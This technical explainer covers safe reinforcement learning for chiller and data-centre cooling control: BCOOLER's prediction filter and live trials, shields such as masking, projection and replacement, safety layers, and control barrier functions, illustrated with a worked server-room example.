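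Many reinforcement learning methods would instead use temporal-difference learning, which updates each estimate towards the immediate reward plus the estimate for the next state. This suits a sum, which splits into the first term and the rest. The highest reading in a moving window doesn't split that way, since the peak may drop out when the window moves. Luo and colleagues also had practical reasons to avoid temporal-difference training, which would have needed many searches through the huge list their agent chooses from.

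Labels taken directly from the records depend on the controller's later decisions in the window as well as on the action being judged. A prediction for 9 °C is therefore a prediction of what happens if the controller chooses 9 °C now and then makes decisions like those in the records. This is only a small problem for BCOOLER, because a 15-minute window with decisions every five minutes includes just two later decisions.

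A short prediction window misses slow effects, however. One constraint barred chillers from switching on and off more than once every two hours. Before switching a chiller off, the controller has to know that the remaining ones can meet the cooling demand for that long, and a 15-minute prediction is too short to show this. Luo and colleagues therefore used handwritten rules instead of the networks to choose the number of running chillers.

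A more basic problem was that early versions of the networks did not use the actions in their predictions. Most of the available records came from the Sequence of Operations, which follows fixed rules, so many of the setpoints hardly varied. As measured by average squared error, the usual measure, a network could predict energy use quite accurately from the weather and the building's load alone. A network that does not use the chilled-water setpoint predicts the same inlet temperature for all five choices. The filter would then pass all of them or none, and the search would have no basis for choosing among them.

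To detect this, the team listed a few dozen relationships that the networks should reproduce. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a load of 200 tons (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW), but less at 800 tons. The team could then change the number of chillers in a recorded example and check whether the prediction changed by the right amount. The average error on these tests became the main criterion for deploying a new version.

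Choosing the input measurements by hand for each group of predictions improved the scores but sometimes increased the squared error. The networks still missed some relationships. They couldn't learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use until the team trained them only on BCOOLER's records and discarded the old controller's, even though the old controller had about ten times as many.

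*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, criticizes research on such models for rarely connecting prediction accuracy with energy saved. BCOOLER's early networks show why accurate predictions may not lead to savings. A filter must predict how different actions change the outcome, and accuracy on past data doesn't measure that ability when the past actions were nearly all alike.

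### Which limits the agent can guarantee

The 59 limits on setpoints had to hold without exception, and the agent could ensure this by checking each setpoint before recommending it. Confirming that 9 °C lies between 6 and 10 °C takes one comparison and doesn't depend on the weather. The building management system also ran its own safety checks and could alter an action before passing it to the equipment.

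Limits on sensor readings are harder to check because they apply to future readings. The inlet temperature half an hour from now depends on the setpoint, the outdoor temperature, what the servers do next and the heat already in the room. Even a simple limit, such as keeping a temperature at or below 45 °F, requires the agent to avoid actions that would break it later. Some limits were more complicated, including one where the highest permitted temperature depended on six other quantities, some measured live and others set by the facility manager.

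Luo and colleagues couldn't guarantee future readings, and nobody could give them a penalty for each breach. The choice among the five setpoints depends on the size of that penalty. At $\alpha = 0$, the 10 °C setpoint is predicted to exceed the limit by 0.3 degrees and saves 5 kW compared with 9 °C. A penalty of 10 kW per degree adds 3 kW to its score, so the agent still chooses 10 °C, but a penalty of 20 kW per degree adds 6 kW, so the agent chooses 9 °C. A facility manager can say that the limit is 27 °C but may not know whether the penalty should be 10 or 20 kW per degree. BCOOLER would have needed a penalty for each of its 24 sensor limits.

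The same difficulty was also a reason against training a single network to output the setpoints directly, since its reward would have had to balance energy against every limit. With a filter, the manager states each limit in the sensor's units and doesn't have to decide how much it should weigh against energy. The method is one of a family that allows only actions that pass a check, but its check is only as accurate as the ten networks' predictions.

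### When no candidate is left

Suppose the operator lowers the server room's limit to 24 °C. With $\alpha = 1$, even the coldest water, at 6 °C, fails with a value of 24.2 °C, so the agent has no setpoint to choose from. The safety margin causes this, because 6 °C would exactly meet the limit with $\alpha = 0$, although the limit was already at the edge of what the plant could do.

At some decisions during its trials, BCOOLER produced no action because successive rounds of filtering had removed every candidate. The usual cause was a conflict between limits, which is easy to create by accident. For example, one rule might let the chilled-water setpoint change by at most 1 °C at a time, while another requires it to be at least 8 °C when it is cold outside. Each rule is sensible, but if the setpoint is 6 °C when the weather turns cold, no new setpoint satisfies both.

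Facility managers had never had to write down their limits so exactly. They could recognize a problem when they saw one, which is much easier than listing every possible problem in advance. Luo and colleagues traced each failure to the limits that conflicted, then worked out with Trane which of those limits the plant needed.

The team found other limits that were too tight by comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old controller, the Sequence of Operations. Several times the old controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if its limits had allowed it. The team and Trane relaxed those limits. The old controller's use of these actions was some evidence that they were acceptable, which made it less worrying to relax limits that blocked BCOOLER's choices.

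While engineers resolve a conflict, a fallback controller has to run the plant. BCOOLER's fallback was the Sequence of Operations, the older set of control rules, which ran the plant by default. BCOOLER's recommendations took effect only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the Sequence of Operations automatically if BCOOLER produced no action or broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount. The team or Trane could also switch BCOOLER off by hand, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume.

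If 6 °C water leaves the inlet air at 24.2 °C, handing over to the old rules won't bring it below 24 °C, because they have the same five setpoints to choose from. But the old rules are a known way of running the plant, and they don't depend on the agent's predictions. In the server room, one could argue for choosing 6 °C instead, since it comes closest to the limit. That works less well with 24 sensor limits, because the agent would need the penalties that nobody could supply to decide which limits to break.

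### Searching for low energy also finds mistakes

A filter that is nearly always right can still let the agent choose badly, because the agent doesn't pick at random from the candidates that pass. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 candidates would break a limit. If the filter removes 99% of those and keeps all 90,000 safe candidates, 100 unsafe ones remain, about 0.1% of the list. An agent that chose at random would take an unsafe action about once in 900 decisions, or roughly once every three days at BCOOLER's pace.

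But the agent chooses the candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, and in a cooling plant the unsafe candidates often use less energy because they remove too little heat. If one of the 100 unsafe candidates that pass the filter has a lower predicted energy use than every safe candidate, the agent chooses it. If this happens at every decision, the agent acts unsafely every time, even though the filter is 99% accurate.

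The same effect appears with the five setpoints. Suppose that on the hot afternoon 10 °C, which uses the least power, would overheat the room, and that the filter wrongly passes it at 1% of decisions. A random choice among the five would select it at only 0.2% of decisions. The agent selects it at the full 1%, about once a day, because it chooses 10 °C whenever the filter allows it.

How much worse this gets with 100,000 candidates depends on how correlated the errors are. If each of the 10,000 unsafe candidates had an independent 1% chance of passing the filter, some would pass at practically every decision. In practice the errors tend to be correlated, because the same ten networks judge all the candidates and neighbouring candidates differ by a fraction of a degree. At the other extreme, the filter could reject all 10,000 at 99 decisions and pass all 10,000 at the hundredth. The average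 miss rate would still be 1%, but unsafe candidates would pass at only 1% of decisions. The useful measure is therefore the fraction of decisions at which at least one cheap unsafe candidate passes, which can't be worked out from the average miss rate over candidates.

The margin $\alpha\sigma$ gives limited protection against accepting candidates that exceed the limit. If prediction errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a candidate whose true peak is just above the limit passes 16% of the time at $\alpha = 1$ and 2.3% of the time at $\alpha = 2$. One whose true peak is $\sigma$ above the limit passes 2.3% of the time at $\alpha = 1$, so most of the violations that pass should be small. The assumption is optimistic, however, because $\sigma$ measures how much the networks' predictions differ, and networks trained on the same records can make similar predictions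 that are all wrong.

BCOOLER's energy score also includes a penalty for disagreement among the networks, which makes the agent less likely to choose a candidate because one or two networks wrongly predict an energy saving. The penalty doesn't help when a candidate really does use little energy but its predicted temperature is wrong.

The 1% is only an illustration, because Luo and colleagues didn't measure a selection effect of this kind. The impossible free cooling that Zhao and colleagues' agent exploited is a related case from simulation. Their near-optimal reference for chilled water also came from a search, in which they simulated each candidate setpoint in every operating hour and kept the cheapest. They used the same simulator for the search and for testing, which protected the search from mismatches between its predictions and the test results. An agent that searches with learned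 predictions and then acts on a real plant lacks that protection.

### The live trials

Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER at two sites for about three months each. One was a university plant that cooled several campus buildings, and the other served a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. A chart in the 2022 paper shows savings from one of the trials between 19 July and 1 November 2021.

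BCOOLER and the Sequence of Operations controlled the plant on alternate days, so that both met similar weather and patterns of use. The analysis excluded the first two hours after each changeover, when the previous controller's actions still affected the plant. It then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers only within each group. This is a good design for a plant where two controllers can't be tested under identical conditions.

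Rawat attributes the savings of about 9% to the university and about 13% to the mixed-use building, based on the order in which Luo and colleagues list the sites. Both savings are relative to the old rules, which engineers had tuned before the trials began. Some of the savings came from making colder condenser water than the old rules did, which used more power in the cooling towers but saved more in the chillers.

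BCOOLER beat the old rules even in hot weather and at high load, but it saved more energy in cool weather and at low load. Luo and colleagues suggest that a controller has fewer choices when the plant is running near full capacity. The average saving over three months in late summer and autumn therefore doesn't apply directly to a whole year. It applies least well to a hot spell, when a limit like the server room's is hardest to keep.

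At one site, for which the paper charts each sensor limit separately, BCOOLER stayed within the limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. Some limits were too tight, and both controllers broke them until the team and Trane fixed them. The savings therefore didn't come from a large increase in breaches. We can't judge the filter by itself from these results, because the limits changed during the comparison and the building management system took over whenever BCOOLER went too far past one.

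The trials also don't show which parts of the system mattered. An ablation, which removes one part at a time, would have required running two versions of the agent side by side through a full range of conditions, and three months was too short for that. The effect of setting $\alpha = 0$, or of removing the hand-written rules for the chillers, is therefore unknown. Luo and colleagues offer several possible reasons why the savings grew over time: more data, software fixes and autumn weather that left more room to optimise. Neither site had a near-optimal reference like the one Zhao and colleagues computed, so a saving of 13% could be most of what was available or only a small part of it.

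There have been few later trials on this scale. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers and concluded that field demonstrations remain rare. They also ask for better experimental protocols and fuller reporting of labour and cost. BCOOLER illustrates the need for such reporting, since much of the work went into tests, data cleaning and negotiations over limits.

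Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the closest successor in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on existing records, without letting it try out actions during training. They report savings of 14 to 21% on cooling energy and no breach of any safety or operating limit in 2,000 hours of experiments at a working data centre. This is a stronger claim about limits than the one for BCOOLER, but it doesn't show that the method is better, because the plants and the limits differ. Luo and colleagues point out that demand in a Google data centre tends to be fairly stable, while demand in a commercial building changes with the number of people in it, and steady demand makes a sensor reading easier to predict.

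### Was Google's earlier system reinforcement learning?

BCOOLER grew out of a system that Google used in its own data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how that system chooses actions. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how different combinations of actions will affect energy use. The system discards low-confidence actions and picks the one predicted to use the least energy within a set of safety limits. The local control system then checks the chosen action again, and the plant can return to its old rules at any time.

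Their post reports average savings of around 30%, up from 12% when the system first took direct control nine months earlier. These savings are measured against the data centres' own past performance, which gives weaker evidence than a comparison on alternating days. An earlier version, which only made recommendations to human operators, became known for a 40% cut in cooling energy. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics later faulted that figure because it was neither peer reviewed nor reproducible.

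Gamble and Gao never call the Google system reinforcement learning, but *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists it among real-world deployments of reinforcement learning. Rawat counts BCOOLER as reinforcement learning but won't count the Google system until a public primary source shows that it used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. A predictive controller uses a model to plan ahead and doesn't need to learn a policy from rewards.

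Luo and colleagues come close to being that source. Several of them worked at DeepMind or Google, and they write that BCOOLER's core reinforcement learning algorithm is similar to the one that cooled Google's data centres. They don't describe the older system in enough detail to show how similar the two algorithms are, but the two seem likely to belong to the same family.

An agent that predicts the next 15 minutes for each candidate setpoint and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost closely resembles predictive control with a learned model. Luo and colleagues call it reinforcement learning because the agent re-estimates the value of its actions every day from data that include its own decisions, and uses the new estimates to improve its policy. Within a single afternoon, while the networks are fixed, both approaches would choose the same one of the five setpoints.

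## Hard constraints that admit only checked actions

BCOOLER's filter checked each action over only the next 15 minutes, which is too short for some decisions. Suppose the agent in the server room can also switch off the chiller, which must then stay off for two hours to protect its compressor. While the chiller is off, the room warms by 0.5 °C every 15 minutes. The inlet air is at 24 °C when the agent is choosing whether to switch the chiller off.

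| Minutes since switching off | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 90 | 105 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet air (°C) | 24.5 | 25.0 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 | 27.5 | 28.0 |

A check that covers only the next reading predicts 24.5 °C and accepts the action. The seventh reading is 27.5 °C, which breaks the limit. The same check would predict this breach at the 90-minute mark, but the chiller can't restart for another half hour, so the only action left is to stay off, which fails the check. The mistake was accepting the first action, when the room was still three degrees below its limit.

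Predicting eight steps ahead would prevent this particular mistake, but a longer plan can stay within the limit throughout and still end in a state from which a breach is unavoidable. The check therefore also has to cover the room's state at the end of the plan.

### States from which the limit can hold for good

The state must include everything that affects future safety. Here that means the inlet temperature $x$ and the number $k$ of 15-minute steps for which the chiller must still stay off. Those steps will add $0.5k$ degrees, so the limit can hold only if

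$$x + 0.5k \le 27.$$

If a running chiller with 6 °C water can always stop the room from warming further, then every state that satisfies the inequality has an action leading to another such state. At 24.5 °C with seven steps to go, the left side is 28, so the room is within its limit but certain to exceed it. Switching the chiller off sets $k$ to 8, so the agent may do so only at 23 °C or below.

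Control theorists call a set of states $V$ control-invariant if every state in it has at least one action that keeps the system inside it, whatever disturbance the model allows. If $F(s,a)$ is the set of states that could follow action $a$ in state $s$, the condition is

$$\text{for every } s\in V \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } F(s,a)\subseteq V.$$

If every state in $V$ also satisfies the limit, a controller that starts in $V$ can satisfy the limit forever. The largest such set is the viable set.

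One way to find the viable set is to start with all states at or below 27 °C, remove those from which every action leads outside the set, and repeat until no more states are removed. In the server room, the first round removes states above 26.5 °C with at least one off-step remaining, and the second removes those above 26 °C with at least two. The eighth round sets the 23 °C limit for switching off.

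Computing a viable set is easy with two state variables and hard with many. Krasowski and colleagues note that Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability analysis, an exact method, becomes infeasible beyond about four state variables. Methods that follow whole sets of states forward in time scale better, but they can handle only sets of certain shapes. BCOOLER's networks took in 50 sensor readings, so computing an exact viable set for a plant of that size was not realistic.

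A check has a related property, recursive feasibility, if accepting an action now ensures that at least one acceptable action will exist at every later step. The one-step check on the chiller lacks this property because accepting "off" at 24 °C leads to a state where every action fails the check. The check $x + 0.5k \le 27$ has the property.

A controller can also get recursive feasibility without computing the viable set. Before each action, it looks for a plan that keeps to the limit and ends in a small set already known to be control-invariant. If it finds no new plan at the next step, it follows the rest of the old one. For the chiller, a suitable plan would be "stay off for eight steps, then restart with 6 °C water", and the controller would have to find it before switching off.

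### Verified, safe and possible actions

Krasowski and colleagues describe the check as a function $\varphi(s,a)$ that returns 1 if it can verify the action and 0 otherwise. The verified actions lie within the safe ones, which lie within all the actions the agent could take:

$$A_\varphi(s)\subseteq A_s(s)\subseteq A.$$

The check must never accept an unsafe action, even if that means rejecting some safe ones. Suppose the room warms by 0.5 °C per step, but the engineers know only that it warms by at most 0.6 °C. Their check uses 0.6 °C and allows the chiller to switch off only at 22.2 °C or below. Switching off at 22.6 °C would be safe, because the room would reach 26.6 °C, but the check rejects it because the room could reach 27.4 °C at the assumed rate.

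Such a check accepts an action only if every state that could follow respects the limit and has at least one verified action. If the agent starts in a state with a verified action and takes it, the next state therefore respects the limit and also has a verified action. By induction, every later state respects the limit as long as the agent keeps taking verified actions.

If training runs in episodes of fixed length, the last state must be within the limit but doesn't need a verified action, because nothing follows it. This is harmless in a game but can lead to a breach in a plant that keeps running. For example, if episodes end at midnight, the check would let the agent switch the chiller off at 23:00 with the inlet air at 24 °C. The air would be at 26 °C when the episode ended and would exceed the limit at 00:45.

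The induction also needs a model that covers everything the real system can do, which Krasowski and colleagues call a conformant model. It can be much simpler than the plant. For example, it might assume only that the room warms by between 0 and 0.6 °C per step. If a burst of computing warms the room by 0.7 °C in a step, the model no longer covers the real system and the proof doesn't apply. Sensor errors must also stay within known bounds. When nobody can bound the disturbances, a hard guarantee is generally not possible.

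### Masking, projection and replacement

A controller can use such a check to restrict the agent in several ways. Suppose on a hot afternoon the check admits 6, 7 and 8 °C, but the agent's policy favours 10 °C.

| Method | What the plant receives | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | The agent's own choice among 6, 7 and 8 °C | The full set of allowed actions in every state |
| Projection | 8 °C, the nearest allowed setpoint | A measure of distance and a way to minimise it |
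| Replacement by a fail-safe action | 6 °C, if that is the fail-safe setpoint | One verified action |
| Replacement at random | 6, 7 or 8 °C with equal probability | A way to draw from the allowed set |

Masking acts before the agent chooses. It sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=\frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a'\mid s)}.$$

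If the policy gives the five setpoints, from coldest to warmest, probabilities of 5, 10, 15, 30 and 40%, the masked policy chooses 6, 7 and 8 °C with probabilities of 17, 33 and 50%. An agent that learns Q values must also apply the mask to its updates. Otherwise it would estimate a hot state's value from the low power use of 10 °C water, which the mask excludes. BCOOLER's filter is also a mask, but it uses learned predictions instead of a verified check.

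With a handful of setpoints, the controller can check each one. Masking is harder when the action can take any value in a range. Krasowski and colleagues propose stretching or shrinking the agent's full range to fit the allowed one, but their method requires both ranges to have the same centre. If the full range is 6 to 10 °C and the allowed part is 6 to 8.5 °C, the largest allowed interval centred on 8 °C is 7.5 to 8.5 °C, so the method discards the allowed setpoints below 7.5 °C, including those that give the coldest and safest water.

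Projection and replacement act after the agent has chosen an action. Researchers call a component that checks and corrects actions at run time a shield. If an action fails the check, projection changes it as little as possible, while replacement discards it and uses a verified action from a fail-safe controller. Replacement takes little computation because the controller has to supply only one such action.

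### A projection that needs no solver

Finding the nearest allowed action usually means solving an optimisation problem at every decision. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) reduced this to a few lines of arithmetic that they call a safety layer. Data-centre cooling was one of its intended uses.

They begin with a model of how the action changes the quantity that has a limit. If $c$ is the present inlet temperature and $c'$ the next one, the model is

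$$c' \approx c + g(s)^{\top}a.$$

A small neural network computes the sensitivities $g(s)$ from the state. The effect of the action can therefore differ between a hot afternoon and a cold night, but within any one state it is a straight line. If the policy proposes the action $\mu$ and the limit is $C$, the safety layer solves

$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\lVert a-\mu\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+g^{\top}a\le C.$$

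When $\mu$ already satisfies the constraint, the layer leaves it alone. When it doesn't, the nearest allowed action lies exactly on the limit. To find it, add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda$:

$$L(a,\lambda)=\tfrac12\lVert a-\mu\rVert^2+\lambda\,(c+g^{\top}a-C).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $a=\mu-\lambda g$. Substituting this into $c+g^{\top}a=C$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives

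$$\lambda^*=\left[\frac{c+g^{\top}\mu-C}{g^{\top}g}\right]^+,\qquad a^*=\mu-\lambda^* g.$$

The numerator is the predicted excess over the limit. The brackets with a plus sign turn a negative value into zero, which covers the case where no correction is needed.

Suppose the water setpoint can range from 6 to 10 °C, and let $a$ be the number of degrees above 8 °C, the setpoint at which the room's temperature holds steady. The inlet air is at 26.4 °C, and each degree above 8 °C warms it by 0.5 °C by the next reading. The agent proposes 10 °C, so $\mu=2$ and the predicted inlet temperature is 27.4 °C, which is 0.4 °C over the limit. The multiplier is $0.4/0.25=1.6$, and the corrected action is $2-1.6\times0.5=1.2$. The plant therefore receives a setpoint of 9.2 °C, for which the model predicts an inlet temperature of exactly 27 °C.

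With several limits, the layer computes a multiplier for each one and applies only the correction with the largest multiplier. This gives the right answer if at most one constraint is active, meaning that at most one has a positive multiplier at the solution. But if the plant serves two rooms with a setpoint each, and the agent proposes setpoints one degree too warm for both, the formula corrects only one room and the other overheats. Dalal and colleagues suggest treating several limits as one, for example by modelling only the smallest distance to any boundary. They tried this with two limits on their simplest task, and it worked about as well. They leave combining more than a few limits to later research.

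The layer also checks only one step ahead, so it would let the agent switch off the chiller at 24 °C. Dalal and colleagues argue that in many physical systems, such as cooling, adjusting within one or a few steps is enough if the limit has some slack. That seems reasonable for a setpoint that can change again in 15 minutes but not for a two-hour lockout. Krasowski and colleagues class the safety layer with methods that offer probabilistic guarantees because its learned model may miss an unsafe action.

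Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks, in which an agent steers a ball or a spaceship without touching a boundary. They first recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task to train the sensitivity model, a network with only ten hidden units. During the reinforcement learning that followed, agents with the safety layer never touched a boundary in any of ten runs per task. Agents penalized near the boundary crossed it in a large share of episodes at all six penalty margins tested. These results exclude the initial random episodes, which could end in a collision, so the same experiment on a working data centre would have needed a safer way to collect data.

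One comparison used training data recorded with a single random action held for a whole episode. This made the model's predictions more accurate, but the safety layer worked less well. BCOOLER's early networks had the same problem.

### What correction does to learning

Suppose the agent proposes 10 °C and the shield sends 7 °C to the plant. The agent now has to learn from an action it didn't choose, and there are four ways to record what happened:

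- Record 10 °C with the reward that 7 °C earned.
- Record 10 °C with that reward minus a penalty for needing a correction.
- Record 7 °C with its own reward.
- Record both the penalised 10 °C and the 7 °C.

If training records the proposed action without penalizing corrections, the agent may be unable to tell that its action was changed. For example, if a fail-safe controller changes both 9 °C and 10 °C to 7 °C, proposing any of the three temperatures leads to the same next state and reward. The agent has no reason to stop proposing 10 °C, so it may depend on the shield indefinitely.

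Recording the corrected action accurately describes what the plant did. It suits off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions another controller chose. On-policy algorithms assume that the data come from the current policy, and a shield that often intervenes breaks that assumption. Policy-gradient algorithms may also need to include the correction in the gradient, which the safety layer allows because its formula is differentiable almost everywhere.

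The methods also change which actions the agent tries. Projection moves every rejected proposal to the edge of the allowed set, so the agent often tries 8 °C water and rarely anything colder. A fail-safe controller similarly concentrates the trials at 6 °C. Random replacement spreads the trials evenly, which helps exploration but interferes when the agent tries to use what it has learned. Masking doesn't change how the agent explores within the allowed set.

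Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods in 2022 on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum upright, and holding a drone steady in a vertical plane while random forces of limited size push it. They computed a control-invariant set for each task and used the same set with every method, so differences in the check couldn't affect the comparison. They trained five algorithms with ten random seeds each, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the drone.

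No shielded or masked agent left the safe set. On the drone task, unshielded agents continued to leave it during training even after their performance had levelled off. Replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking and needed fewer interventions. Masking did well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the drone, where the requirement for a centred range was more restrictive. With projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the optimiser without a solution, and actions at the edge of the allowed set often led to states with very few allowed actions.

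Recording the proposal with a penalty worked best for both replacement and projection. The difference was large in some cases. In 30 test episodes on the pendulum, one on-policy algorithm with projection averaged a reward of −0.52 if it had learned from the corrected actions, and the shield intervened at 28% of steps. With the penalty, the average was −0.14 and the shield didn't intervene at all. (Zero is the best possible reward.)

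The drone has six state variables and the pendulum two, and no test used a building or a cooling plant. Krasowski and colleagues say the ranking still needs to be tested on harder benchmarks. Masking still seems the natural choice for the server room, because checking five setpoints takes almost no time and the agent never has to learn from an action it didn't choose.

### Barrier functions and slack

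A check at the limit allows the room to go from 25 °C to 27 °C in a single step. A control barrier function slows the approach instead. It is a function $h(s)$ that is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside it, such as $h=27-x$. If the state changes at the rate $m(s)+b(s)a$, every action must satisfy

$$\nabla h(s)\,\big(m(s)+b(s)\,a\big)\ \ge\ -\kappa(h(s)),$$

where $\kappa$ is an increasing function with $\kappa(0)=0$. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. The state can move quickly towards the edge while it is far away, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all once it arrives.

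A version for 15-minute steps might let the gap to 27 °C shrink by at most a quarter per step. At 25 °C the room could warm by up to 0.5 °C, and at 26.6 °C by only 0.1 °C. The condition is linear in the action, so standard solvers can quickly find the nearest action that satisfies it.

The hard part is finding $h$. For the switched-off chiller, $h=27-0.5k-x$ works, but $27-x$ doesn't, because near the limit no available action can slow the warming. While the chiller is off, $x$ rises by 0.5 and $k$ falls by 1 at each step, so $h$ stays the same. Writing down this function requires knowing about the two-hour rule, and in a large plant the right function may be as difficult to find as the viable set.

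Sometimes no action satisfies the constraint. Suppose a burst of computing pushes the inlet air to 28.5 °C. In the model used for the safety layer, even 6 °C water brings it down only to 27.5 °C by the next reading. The optimisation problem has no solution, and a controller without a fallback has no setpoint to send. Adding a slack variable $\xi$ avoids this:

$$\min_{a,\ \xi\ge0}\ \tfrac12(a-\mu)^2+\rho\,\xi\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+g\,a\le C+\xi.$$

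The limit may now be violated by $\xi$ degrees, with a penalty of $\rho$ per degree. If the agent proposes 10 °C and $\rho$ is at least 8, the best answer is a sensible setpoint of 6 °C for the water, with a slack of $\xi = 0.5$ °C.

But the limit is now soft in every state, including those where an action could satisfy it. In the earlier case, the inlet air was at 26.4 °C and the safety layer chose a setpoint of 9.2 °C. With slack and a penalty weight of $\rho=1$, the setpoint becomes 9.5 °C and the room reaches 27.15 °C, even though an allowed setpoint exists. The setpoint returns to 9.2 °C only if $\rho$ is at least 1.6, the multiplier from the earlier calculation. Because the multiplier varies between states, designers who use slack only for emergencies set $\rho$ very high.

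Dalal and colleagues tried this penalised form with a neural network that wasn't linear in the action. The method corrected unsafe actions, but it needed an iterative search at every decision and a separate penalty weight for each limit, and the search could stop at a solution that was only locally optimal.

### Shields for energy systems and data centres

Krasowski and colleagues found 47 papers on provably safe reinforcement learning. Six concern power and energy systems, including one on district cooling, and all six used simulators. In one of the six, *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2022), an agent chooses setpoints every 15 minutes for a gas boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power unit, a heat store and a battery. Limits on each machine's output are easy to build into the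 range of actions, but the requirement that heat production match demand to within 15% needs a check.

They tested two shields of their own, along with OptLayer, an existing projection method, and an agent with no shield. SafeFallback replaces a rejected action with one chosen by a simple rule, which runs the combined heat and power unit first and uses the boiler for any remaining heat demand. GiveSafe penalises the agent and makes it propose again until an action passes. Each figure below averages five runs, with 15 simulated years of training per run. The scores combine energy cost with unmet or excess heat, and are percentages of the trained, unshielded agent's score.

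| Method | Score before training | Score after training | Heat mismatch before training | Heat mismatch after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 35.5% | 100% | 146% | 21.0% |
| SafeFallback | 94.6% | 102.9% | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| GiveSafe | 82.8% | 98.2% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| OptLayer | 77.8% | 104.0% | 15.6% | 10.4% |

The agent without a shield never learned to stay within 15%. It needed about two years and five months of simulated operation to reach the score that SafeFallback had before any training. Most of SafeFallback's early score came from its rule, a few lines of conventional logic, because the check rejected most of the untrained agent's random proposals. Training then added about eight points.

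Ceusters and colleagues describe their guarantee as hard, but its accuracy depends on learned models of each machine's heat output. The models' mean errors were at most about 1.4% of a machine's range. OptLayer used cruder linear models and slightly exceeded the limit before training. The study also leaves out minimum off-times and limits on how fast a machine can change its output, so it doesn't test a shield on decisions like switching off the chiller.

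In *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) use projection with a physics-based model. Their agent sets the temperature and flow of the air that cools the servers, and the room air must stay at or below 32 °C. When they relied on a penalty in the reward, the agent broke this limit more than 1,000 times in 50 simulated days of training, sometimes by more than 15 °C.

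A linear safety layer fits this problem badly because room temperature is not linear in airflow. At steady state, the temperature difference between the room and the supply air is proportional to the servers' power divided by the airflow. Suppose the supply air is at 15 °C and the room is 10 degrees warmer at full flow. Halving the flow doubles the difference, so the room reaches 35 °C. A straight line fitted near full flow predicts only 30 °C, so a check that used it would accept an unsafe action.

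Wang and colleagues also tried a neural network that can represent such curves. When they trained it on random actions, its average error was below 0.5 °C, but those data included overheated rooms. When they trained it on records from a conventional controller, it predicted unsafe conditions poorly. The physical equation, fitted to the same records, was accurate to within 0.9 °C on average because its form already describes what happens at low airflow. Only one unknown parameter has to be estimated from the records.

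The Safari system starts by training the agent to imitate the conventional controller. This alone shortened the later learning from about 400 days to 50. Safari then predicts the temperature each proposed action would produce and, if the prediction exceeds 32 °C, searches for the smallest change to the action that brings the prediction back within the limit. One version of the search took at most 0.2 seconds. Another version assumes that the servers' power will rise as steeply over the next 15 minutes as it ever has in the records, which is a simple way to make the model account for more of what could happen.

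In simulations of two types of cooling system in the climates of Singapore and Chicago, Safari used 18 to 26.6% less power than conventional control, counting both servers and cooling. It broke the temperature limit 94.5 to 99% less often than the agent with a penalty. The limit is a hard constraint in Safari, but an average error of 0.9 °C is enough to let some unsafe actions through.

Hedayat, Ziarati and Manganelli (2025), in *A Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning Framework for HVAC Optimization*, build the limits into the agent's network. A final layer keeps each setpoint within its range and restricts how far it can move in five minutes. A room's setpoint, for example, must stay between 20 and 24 °C and can change by at most 0.5 °C at a time. The layer uses a smooth curve instead of a sharp cut-off, so it also reduces requested changes that are within the limit. By their formula,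 a requested change of 0.5 °C becomes 0.38 °C.

The layer enforces limits on commands, like BCOOLER's setpoint limits, but not on the air in the rooms. Separate penalties discourage impossible humidity levels and discomfort. In a simulated office with five zones, the agent still had 0.4 violations a day with the layer, compared with 2.6 without it. A conventional planner with imperfect forecasts had none because it treated its comfort limits as hard, but it used 9% more energy.

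The abstract reports larger effects, with 34.7% less electricity use than a rule-based controller and 98.6% fewer violations than the agent without the layer. The comparison table supports savings of about 12% and about 85% fewer violations. The abstract refers to a year and the table to 30 single days per run, which may explain part of the gap. The smaller figures are safer to use, but both come from a simulator that Hedayat and colleagues did not calibrate to a real building.

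### What caution costs

A check may reject safe actions, so a common objection is that shielded agents will be too cautious to be useful. Krasowski and colleagues mention the extreme case of a self-driving car that stays parked at the roadside forever.

In these studies, shields lowered performance only slightly, if at all, and the shielded agent often did better. In the 2022 benchmark, replacement and projection with a penalty both earned more reward than the average unshielded agent. Ceusters and colleagues' shielded agents scored between 1.8% below and 4% above the unshielded one. Hedayat and colleagues' agent used 4% less energy with its constraint layer than without it. Dalal and colleagues' agents could not learn the spaceship tasks without the safety layer. Shielded agents have fewer actions to explore, and collisions don't keep cutting their training short.

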